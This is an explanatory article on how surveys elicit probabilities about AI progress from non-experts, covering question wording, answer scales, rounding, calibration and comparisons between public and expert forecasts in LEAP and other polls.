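# Asking non-experts for probabilities about AI: how it is done and what the answers show

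## What is being asked when a non-expert gives a probability about AI?

Pollsters and forecasting organisations sometimes ask people outside the field of artificial intelligence (AI) how likely some development in AI is, such as machines doing most paid work better than people within ten years, or an AI system proving a famous theorem by 2030. The answers are usually percentages. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a person to state a belief in a form that others can record and compare. A non-expert is someone who neither researches nor builds AI. This includes both a retired nurse on a polling company's panel and a professional forecaster who has never trained a model, so it matters who answered, exactly what they were asked, and why.

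### From the question to the number

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports on one round of a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes of $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. The respondents were 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects and are usually not AI specialists.

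In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his own answer, starting with the question's wording. For AI to "substantially assist", five mathematicians from the relevant field would have to agree that its part was original and important, and that it probably could not have come about without AI. "Solved" meant recognized as solved by the Clay Institute, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize Problem solved so far, seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement. That was enough for Mayland to put the probability for 2027 close to zero before he considered AI at all.

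Then he looked for a base rate, meaning how often such things have happened before. The problems were about a century old on average, and one of the seven had been solved. He did not know how much weight to give AI's scores on mathematical benchmarks. He was influenced most by a remark early in 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution to one of the problems might be a year and a half away, and Mayland had to decide how far to believe it. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and asked himself whether it had been too high or too low. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress. He wrote 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

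The 40% is a subjective probability, which is how strongly one person expects the event given the information he has. It is not a frequency, because the 2020s happen only once. Its meaning is usually explained through bets. If a ticket pays $1 when the event happens, a person whose probability is 40% considers 40 cents a fair price at which to buy or sell it. A person's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. A problem solved by 2027 is still solved in 2040, so Mayland's three figures could only rise or stay level. The differences between them imply a 38% chance of a solution between the first and second dates and a 40% chance between the second and third, which leaves 20% for later or never.

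Two people can give different probabilities for the same event without either making a mistake, because they know different things. Mayland gave this as one reason his estimate was so far above the panel's, where the median for 2030 was about 20% for both experts and superforecasters.

### Resolution

A forecasting question needs an event, a date and a rule for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. The Millennium question now shows why the rule matters. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and the next day two organisations that work on the proof-checking language Lean and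 its mathematical library endorsed it. The event has happened in the ordinary sense, but the question has not resolved. The Clay Institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports. Because there is also a two-year wait, the 2027 version of the question will resolve as "no" even if a journal publishes the proof tomorrow.

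So a forecaster who gave 2% for 2027 after studying the prize rules will get the same credit as one who gave 2% because they believed AI could not do such mathematics, even though that belief has since proved wrong.

Respondents also read the same rule differently, which explains part of their apparent disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found from LEAP panelists' written explanations that people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speeding-up of human work as "substantial assistance", while people with low forecasts read the phrase narrowly.

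Those who report the results can also misinterpret the answers. In another LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match to what had happened. The answer is a meta-prediction, a forecast of what other people will answer, but the institute first published the figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A respondent who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to see it as rapid, should have answered 25% for rapid progress even though she gave it no chance of happening. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

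### Calibration

It is hard to judge a forecaster by one resolved question. If she gave an event a 30% chance and it happened, she was not exactly wrong, because she expected such events to happen three times in ten. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and measuring it takes many forecasts. If she is well calibrated, about 30% of the events she gave a 30% chance should have happened, and about 70% of those she gave a 70% chance.

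Crowds of forecasters can do well on this test. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched the rates at which events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Carlini's *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) applies the same principle to individuals, with a questionnaire of about thirty questions. Half ask for a probability and half for a range that the reader is 90% sure contains the answer, so about nine in ten of a well-calibrated reader's ranges should contain the true answer. Carlini offered yearly reminders up to 2030 so that people could see whether they had been confidently wrong or just guessing.

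A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being helpful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Scoring formulas therefore also reward forecasts that separate the wet days from the dry ones.

### The public's forecasts for 2028

Researchers have polled people about the arrival of intelligent machines for over fifty years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces the practice to 1972, when Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London. Most thought something like human-level machine intelligence would take fifty years or more. The same paper counts eleven further surveys from 2006 on, including polls of conference participants and authors of machine learning papers.

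Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018. They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which machines can perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task, and asked how likely it was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, published in January 2019, reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, as a 2016 survey of AI researchers had done. The public's average reached 50% in 2026, while the researchers' average, under a stricter definition, reached 50% in 2061.

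The full spread of answers, in percent of respondents, was this:

| Chance that it will exist | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5–20% | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 20–40% | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| 40–60% | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 60–80% | 21 | 18 | 12 |
| 80–95% | 11 | 22 | 14 |
| More than 95% | 7 | 18 | 41 |
| I don't know | 13 | 14 | 16 |

The last column shows why it matters which average a report uses. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their count. The two agree when answers are spread evenly around the centre. For 2068, most answers are near the top of the scale, but a few are spread all the way down to the bottom, which lowers the mean to 80% while the median stays at 88%. The most common answer, "more than 95%", was higher than both.

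The much-quoted median of 54% for 2028 is actually the mean of the answers people gave. GovAI assigned each band a single value (30%, 50%, 70% and so on), and no band has the value 54%. In summary statistics, however, GovAI gave everyone who had answered "I don't know" or skipped a question the average of the other answers, and for 2028 the median respondent was one of these people, who had given no forecast. Among the 1,743 respondents who did choose a band, the median choice was 40–60%, so "about even" is a fair description either way.

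Other surveys followed. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a list of American ones. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* includes the public's median predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive.

The ten-year period ends in 2028. Zhang and Dafoe named no judge and no test, so people may well dispute the outcome, and a single outcome could hardly prove a forecast near even odds wrong anyway. In April and May 2026, the median expert on LEAP gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the middle date if that happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that is stricter than Zhang and Dafoe's in requiring the system to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, but looser in covering only occupations that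 are mainly non-physical. Those forecasts also predate the Riemann proof.

### Who the non-experts are

*What does the public think about AI*, GovAI's later overview of opinion research, warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Sampling is the easiest to overlook, because headline writers call very different groups "the public".

The strictest way to sample the public is at random. For the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 from a panel it recruits by random selection. Of the panelists it sampled, 91% responded, but Pew puts the response rate at 3% after counting people who refused to join the panel or later left it. For Zhang and Dafoe, YouGov instead interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000 matched to the population on gender, age, race and education. Such methods can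 correct for having too many graduates, but not for having too many people who like reading about AI, unless somebody has measured that interest in the whole population.

Other respondents are paid to answer online. Zhang and Dafoe tested their questions in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where people choose which surveys to take. LEAP's public group is mostly made up of people who were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights the group's answers to match the US population.

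Self-selected readers are even less representative of the public. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, collected 548 responses through a link in an article on the website The Conversation about a poker-playing program. Among these readers, 85% had a degree, and the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2039, compared with 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists. Enthusiasm affects who replies even among specialists. Walsh notes that in an earlier survey 64% of the delegates to a conference on AGI responded, compared with 31% of everyone invited, and that the delegates typically predicted earlier dates. Communities that follow AI closely are also weighted toward enthusiasts. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, the median date for AGI was 2031 in April 2025.

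The original superforecasters were the most accurate two percent of participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the company Good Judgment Inc has since certified others. They may know no more about neural networks than Walsh's readers, but they check the prize rules and have shown skill on geopolitical questions.

One of these groups' answers cannot be used in place of another's, even with a fixed correction, because the gap between groups depends on the question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the same survey, the institute asked how long the tasks a model could complete at that success rate would be by the end of 2026.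 The three groups gave similar answers of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours, respectively.

A percentage in a survey about AI can also be a share of respondents rather than a probability. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of a random sample of Swedes. 1,026 people replied, and 28.4% expected AI to lead to machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans. This is the share who picked "will" over "will not". If every respondent thought the chance was 40%, the share could be zero, because they might all pick "will not" as the likelier outcome.

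### Why anyone asks

Some people ask non-experts for probabilities in order to predict what will happen with AI. They need accurate answers, so surveying the public is useful to them only if it adds something to the forecasts of better-informed people. Others want to learn what people believe and how firmly they believe it. A badly wrong probability is still useful for that purpose, as long as the respondent believes it.

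Zhang and Dafoe wanted to learn what the public thought. GovAI argued that public sentiment had shaped American debates on immigration and climate change and would probably come to matter for AI. If no high-level machine intelligence exists at the end of 2028, their survey will still be evidence that Americans in 2018 thought it about as likely as not within a decade, and that more of them expected harm from it (34%) than good (26%). A legislator in 2018 could have used those findings without needing the forecast to be accurate.

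Confusion starts when a survey designed to forecast AI is used to measure public expectations, or the reverse. The article that led to Walsh's questionnaire invited readers to contribute to the "wisdom of the crowd", which means it asked them to help make a prediction. The paper then treats their answers as evidence of what the public expects, and concludes that those expectations may need dampening. But the article's readers were too educated and too interested in AI to represent the public.

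A percentage alone also reveals little about how firmly a person holds a view. One person may answer 50% after reading for an hour and finding the evidence balanced, while another has no idea and picks the middle.

### Where the answer comes from

A non-expert who gives a probability about AI may have reasoned from evidence to their own conclusion. They may instead have deferred, adopting or moving towards someone else's conclusion because that person holds it. Or the number may be a non-attitude, a survey answer given only because an interviewer asked for one, with no settled belief behind it.

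Real answers mix these. Mayland worked out his 2% from the prize rules, but the largest influence on his 40% was Hassabis's remark, and there he mainly had to judge how far to trust Hassabis. The Forecasting Research Institute found that many LEAP respondents with high forecasts cited the same remark. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

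Non-attitudes are harder to spot, because people without a view can still tick a box. In the 2018 survey, 13% answered "I don't know" for 2028, and another 20% chose the band labelled "equally likely as unlikely", which could mean either a considered judgement of even odds or no view at all. Fors Connolly and colleagues called the answers in their own survey guesses and wrote that it was unclear how informed they were.

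## How do the wording and the answer scale change the number?

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, one American in five chose the band labelled "equally likely as unlikely". If the survey had offered an empty box instead, some of those people would have typed 50, and others might have typed 40 or left it blank. Researchers have found that some such design choices hardly change the average answer. For very small probabilities, though, a change of format lowered the public's median by a factor of several hundred thousand.

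### Eight ways to ask

The sample items below all concern one event: a robot that can cook, clean and do the laundry in an ordinary home without help goes on sale in the United States.

| Format | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Percentage in a text box | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the robot will be on sale by the end of 2035? Type a number. |
| Slider | Mark that chance on a line that runs from 0% to 100%. |
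| Ranges to choose from | Is that chance less than 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or more than 95%? |
| Odds | Fill in the blank: there is a 1-in-___ chance that the robot will be on sale by the end of 2035. |
| Probability for a fixed year | How likely is the robot to be on sale by the end of 2030? By the end of 2040? By the end of 2100? |
| Year for a fixed probability | By what year is there a 10% chance that the robot will be on sale? A 50% chance? A 90% chance? |
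| 90% interval | How many American homes will have one at the end of 2035? Give a low and a high number, so that you are 90% sure the true number is between them. |
| Spread over bins | Divide 100 points among these answers to the same question: none; up to 100,000 homes; 100,000 to 1 million; 1 to 10 million; more than 10 million. |

A text box makes respondents come up with a number themselves, while a slider shows them the whole scale first. Ranges are quick to answer, but someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 has to tick the same "less than 5%" box as someone who thinks it is 4%. Odds let people go as low as they like, but are awkward for likely events, because an 80% chance is 1 in 1.25.

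Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions ask for points on the same curve. Let F(t) be a person's probability that the robot will be on sale by year t. Like Mayland's three figures, F(t) cannot fall as t gets later. A fixed-year question gives t and asks for F(t), while a fixed-probability question gives a probability p and asks for the year in which F(t) reaches p. A consistent person who answers 50% for 2040 should therefore answer 2040 when asked for the 50% year. However, if she gives a probability of n to the robot never going on sale, her curve levels off at 1 − n, and no year corresponds to a higher probability.

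People who give a 90% interval also provide two points on a curve, usually the values they think have a 5% and a 95% chance of being too high. They tend to make these intervals too narrow. People who assign probabilities to bins describe the whole shape of the curve, so their answers can show that they expect either no robots or tens of millions, with little chance of anything in between.

For quantities like this one, researchers have compared bins with quantiles, which are the values a person gives for fixed probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* uses simulated data and responses from 1,147 people who completed five surveys. In the simulation, measuring a forecaster's skill took fewer quantile questions than bin questions. Members of the public may do better still when they build the distribution graphically. *Lay understanding of probability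 distributions* (2014) reports an experiment in which people who did this came closer to the correct answers than people who stated numbers, on all ten measures of accuracy. But the task had correct answers to reproduce, so it tested how well people could express a distribution, which is only part of forecasting robots in 2035.

### The same forecast by date and by probability

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, compared the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats. They asked when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, and defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. Between 8 and 30 May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, choosing them to match the population on sex,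 age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They put the same questions to 582 AI researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. Each respondent got either three dates or three probabilities. The median answers were these:

| Question | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
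| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2075 | 2100 |

The public's median answers from the two formats do not fit on one curve. People who were given years and asked for probabilities gave a median of 60% for 2100, while people who were given probabilities and asked for years gave a median of 2075 for 90%. But the medians for 2034 and 2100 may come from different people, so a curve drawn through them may not match any one person's view. Dreksler and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each respondent's own three answers and found the year in which it passed 50%. Those years did not differ significantly between the formats (p = .882), meaning that if the format made no difference, a gap at least as big would turn up by chance 88% of the time.

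That test covers only the middle of the curve, and results from the formats differ most at the upper end. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the fixed-probability version may have produced dates that are too early there, because respondents could not answer "never".

The researchers also asked everyone for the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience, and the public's median answer was 25%. Someone who gives that answer thinks the chance that it ever happens is 75%, so she can't truthfully name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. At least half of the public sample had this problem, and those who got the fixed-probability format had to name a year anyway, which makes the public's 2075 hard to interpret. The median answer among AI researchers was 10%, which is just low enough to allow a 90% chance.

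The mean is also nearly useless when people answer with a year. After Dreksler and colleagues removed every answer of 9999 or later, the public's median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was still 2179 because some people had typed very distant years. Some of them may have meant "never".

### What a 50% answer means

People who have to type a probability choose 50 unusually often. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) studied surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found more 50s than the other answers would suggest. The excess disappeared when people saw a scale with the possible answers marked on it. The researchers concluded that an empty box leads some people to write 50 for "fifty-fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea.

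Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested this explanation by asking people what they meant by their answers. The 1,020 respondents estimated their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether the number was a good estimate or they did not know. Those who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they did not know. Answers from people who said they did not know were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, which a real estimate of survival should reflect.

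Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, used a follow-up question to distinguish numbers given as estimates from numbers given by people who don't know the chances. The question repeats the respondent's number and offers four descriptions of it. Two call it a relatively good estimate, but in one the person is not quite sure of it, and in the other the person does not like to think about it too much. The other two are "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "No one can know the chances". Someone who has never thought about household robots might choose "no idea", while someone who has read a great deal about them might decide that no one can know.

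The same study shows how much the answer scale matters. Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 5,366 Dutch adults from a randomly selected panel eighteen probability questions, mostly about their health. They randomly assigned each person to answer in a text box, on a line from 0% to 100%, or on the same line with a magnifier that enlarged the area around the first click. In the text box, 31% of answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with 5% on either line.

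Some of that drop came from the software, which stored each click to two decimal places, so a person who aimed at 50 and hit 50.31 did not count as answering 50. After the researchers rounded all answers to whole numbers, 0, 50 and 100 together made up 32% of answers in the text box, 15% on the plain line and 20% with the magnifier. The gap between the text box and the plain line in answers of 50 shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. Even 4 points may overstate the line's effect, since a slightly careless click can also turn an intended 50 into a 51.

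Bruine de Bruin and Carman checked whether the lines had only scattered people's answers at random, which would have made the answers less closely related to people's real circumstances. For example, they compared the stated chance of dying with age, and the stated chance of catching flu without a vaccination with whether people got vaccinated over the next four months. The correlations were about as strong in every format, and where they differed, the lines did slightly better. Average answers did not differ systematically, so a slider mainly changes how answers are spread out. That matters to anyone who wants to know how many people have a view at all. The lines most helped people who were less comfortable with numbers. In the text box, these people gave 0, 50 or 100 about 9 percentage points more often than others did, and on the lines this gap almost disappeared. AI Impacts has compared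 sliders, buttons and text boxes for forecasts of AI.

### Rounding and vague beliefs

Most rounding is less coarse than choosing between 0, 50 and 100. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, asks dozens of probability questions every two years. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examined the answers from 2002 to 2014 and found that most were multiples of 5 or 10. About half the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale, such as 2 or 97, than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite.

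Giustinelli and colleagues suggest reading each answer as a range whose width depends on how that person usually rounds. If someone uses only 0, 50 and 100, an answer of 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75. If she answers in tens, 70 means somewhere between 65 and 75. Working out a person's rounding habits requires many answers from that person, and most AI surveys ask for only a few. Rounding still affects their results. When most people answer in tens, the median can stay at 50% for years while opinion shifts, then jump to 60%.

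Interviewers can also ask how exact a number is. *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2019) reports results from the 2016 round of the same survey, in which people stated their chance of developing dementia and then said whether the number was exact or rounded. Those who had rounded could then give either an exact number or a range. Nearly half of the respondents had a range in mind. The median width was 20 percentage points, and a tenth of these ranges covered 80 points or more.

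In the dementia study, people who first answered 0, 50 or 100 were no vaguer about the probability than everyone else. This complicates the idea that 50% means "I don't know". It also conflicts with the hypothesis behind an earlier model, from *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2013), that all three answers signal great uncertainty about the right probability. More educated people were more likely to have a range in mind, so vagueness wasn't a mark of ignorance. A sizeable share of the people who gave a range gave one that did not include their first answer.

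One line of research measured whether people thought they had an estimate, and the other measured how wide their estimate was. An answer of 50% is still more likely than other answers to come from someone with no view. But an answer of 30% can be just as vague, so a follow-up question asked only of people who answered 50% would miss much of the uncertainty.

### Very small probabilities

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and also surveyed the public. The public sample consisted of college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

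When the institute asked for percentages, the public's median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then asked the same people again, but first showed them a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime). This time they had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

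Since 2% is 1 in 50, the AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000. The institute had both replaced percentages with odds and added the list, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. In a later version, the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several people then chose the lowest probability that was left. Karger suggested that these people might be very badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only meant "very low", the exact figure depends on which events the institute listed.

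Percentages have the opposite problem, because 1% looks like the smallest possible chance to someone who thinks in whole numbers, and even a much larger figure can feel reassuring. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and put the chance at about 15%.

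The public's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in the other, depend heavily on the format, so both are weak evidence of whether people are worried. Superforecasters and experts may be less affected, because they have more practice with probabilities or more settled views, but the institute hadn't tried the odds version on them when Karger gave the interview.

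Health researchers have had the same problem. In the early years of COVID-19, many people in the UK put the chance that an infected person with no risk factors would die at around 5% to 20%, which was much too high. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* suggests this was partly because the disease was frightening and constantly in the news, but also because an "average" risk may feel like 50%, or like the middle of a slider. In the dementia study, Giustinelli and colleagues found that people with an exact but very small probability in mind tended to overstate it at first, then gave lower answers after the follow-up questions.

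Odds can mislead too. Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an unlikely event to be less likely when its chance is given as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200, although the two are equal. Participants read these chances rather than stating their own, but the result is a reason to suspect that asking for answers as "1 in X" lowers estimates. Surveys can also ask for frequencies, meaning how often something happens in a given number of similar cases. *Effects of a Relative-Frequency Elicitation Question on Likelihood Judgment Accuracy* reports that frequency questions produced lower and less scattered answers than probability questions, and fewer claims of complete certainty. Frequency questions suit flu better than human extinction, because for extinction the respondent would have to imagine a thousand worlds like ours.

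Scales can also give more room to small numbers. One early design permanently enlarged the part between 0% and 1%. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) tested whether this lowered people's estimates, and critics have objected that it pulls answers towards the bottom. A two-step version avoids this by showing everyone an ordinary scale first and enlarging that part only for those who answer between 0% and 1%. Earlier work cited by Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that the two-step version led fewer people to answer 0% and made people's estimates better predictors of their attitudes and behaviour. But it would not have helped much with the extinction question, since someone who says 2% because it feels tiny never sees the enlarged part.

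Karger proposed testing question formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and using whichever works best to ask about extinction, because nobody can check an extinction estimate against the outcome and then improve the question. In 2024 the institute had early results from a few hundred people, which suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

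### How the event is described

Experts are sensitive to wording too. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the year with a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Both dates are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers gave them before three years of rapid progress, but the gap still shows how much wording can change a forecast.

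The word "task" may have made respondents think of something short and well defined, like translating a page, while "occupation" made them think of a surgeon or a head teacher, whose work takes responsibility and judgement. Non-experts may also assume things about an event that the question writer didn't intend. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most AI researchers did not think so for any of the abilities on the list. If a pollster asks when AI will be able to work as a judge, many members of the public may therefore be predicting when a machine will have subjective experience, while researchers are predicting when one will write good rulings.

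The definition of subjective experience also matters. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people may become more sceptical when a definition emphasises pleasure and pain, and their own definition mentioned both. Turning a question into a meta-prediction, as LEAP did with its three scenarios, also changes the event people are asked to predict.

### Rules for writing the questions

The evidence supports some practical rules, though more strongly for health questions, where most of the experiments took place, than for AI.

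- Ask for probabilities by fixed dates when the event might never happen. If the study needs years, ask for the chance of "never" first and skip any probability that this rules out. At least half of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample could not have given a truthful year for a 90% chance.
- Show people a plain line marked from 0% to 100% instead of an empty box, and round the clicks to whole numbers before counting the 50s. In the Dutch experiment, the line reduced answers of 0, 50 and 100 without weakening the link between people's answers and their lives. Respondents also rated it slightly above the magnifier.
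- Ask everyone, whatever their answer, whether the number is an estimate or a guess and what range they would accept. People who answer 50% are more likely to have no idea, but in the dementia study other answers were just as vague.
- For risks that may be far below 1%, give random groups of respondents different formats and publish all the results. If the question comes with reference events, publish the list and vary its lowest entry, because some people will choose whatever is at the bottom.
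- Describe the event in two ways that ought to get the same answer, and give each version to a random half of the sample. If the answers are as far apart as the researchers' dates for tasks and occupations, neither should appear in a headline without the other.
- Keep the wording and the scale the same from year to year in a survey that tracks opinion. A pollster who replaces a text box with a slider will probably see fewer people answer 50%, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

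## What do non-experts predict, and where do they differ from experts?

Wording and scale can change a forecast a lot, so the fairest comparisons of experts with the public come from surveys that ask both groups the same questions. LEAP does this, and in August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and a large sample of Americans mostly the same questions about how capable AI would be by 2030. In both projects, the public expected a lot from AI, but usually less than the people who work on it did.

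### Who answers LEAP's questions

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. It describes the surveys as monthly, but it finished the eighth in May 2026, an average of about one every six weeks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the institute chose the kind of experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The panel has 339 members: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Many of the economists and policy specialists have never built an AI system, so LEAP's "experts" are a broader group than AI researchers.

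About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also answer. The institute reweights the public group, but this can't correct for its members being more engaged than the average survey respondent.

For most quantities, LEAP asks each person for a low, a middle and a high value. The person should think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle value, and a 25% chance of exceeding the high value. When the institute reports what "the median expert" expects, it usually means the median of the experts' middle values.

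### What the public expected for 2030 and 2040

These are some results from the first three waves, which LEAP ran in 2025. The first four rows show median forecasts, and the last two show average probabilities.

| Forecast | Experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
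| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that come from drugs discovered with AI, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI is at least as important by 2040 as a "technology of the century", such as electricity | 63% | 43% |
| Chance that AI is at least as important by 2040 as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press | 32% | 22% |

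In the first four rows, the public's forecasts are about half to two thirds of the experts', but the public still expected large changes. Self-driving cars made 0.27% of ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, so a forecast of 12% implies a more than fortyfold increase in six years. For work hours, the public's median forecast was five times the 2% that the survey gave as the current share.

Among forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly indicated more AI progress, the public's median implied less progress than the experts' in 71% and more in 21%. In the rest, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

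The two groups' predictions also overlap heavily. Murphy and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen expert was only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. Experts disagree widely with each other. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the sales of new drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%. The public's median of 15% would have been an ordinary answer for an expert.

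On some questions the gap is small or reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers LEAP's fourth wave, from late 2025. LEAP asked how many gigawatts of electrical capacity the world's largest data centres would have by the end of 2030. The figure for 2024 was 36, and the median forecasts were 92 for experts, 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public. LEAP also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The public's median date was the earliest, at 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

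### Agreement about this year, disagreement about the next ten

The gap in dates was much wider in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when LEAP asked about eight-hour software tasks. Superforecasters predicted 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037, although the three groups had nearly agreed in their forecasts for the end of 2026.

The public and superforecasters gave almost the same forecast for the end of 2026 but differed on how quickly growth would continue after that. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could manage tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, a doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes less than one and a half further doublings, but the public's median date for reaching 8 hours was more than a decade later. Superforecasters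 expected that growth to take a year or two.

The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps nobody in the public group held both views. People who thought AI might never manage eight-hour tasks would also have pushed the median date back. But a gap this large suggests that many in the group expected the recent trend to hold for the current year and then slow sharply.

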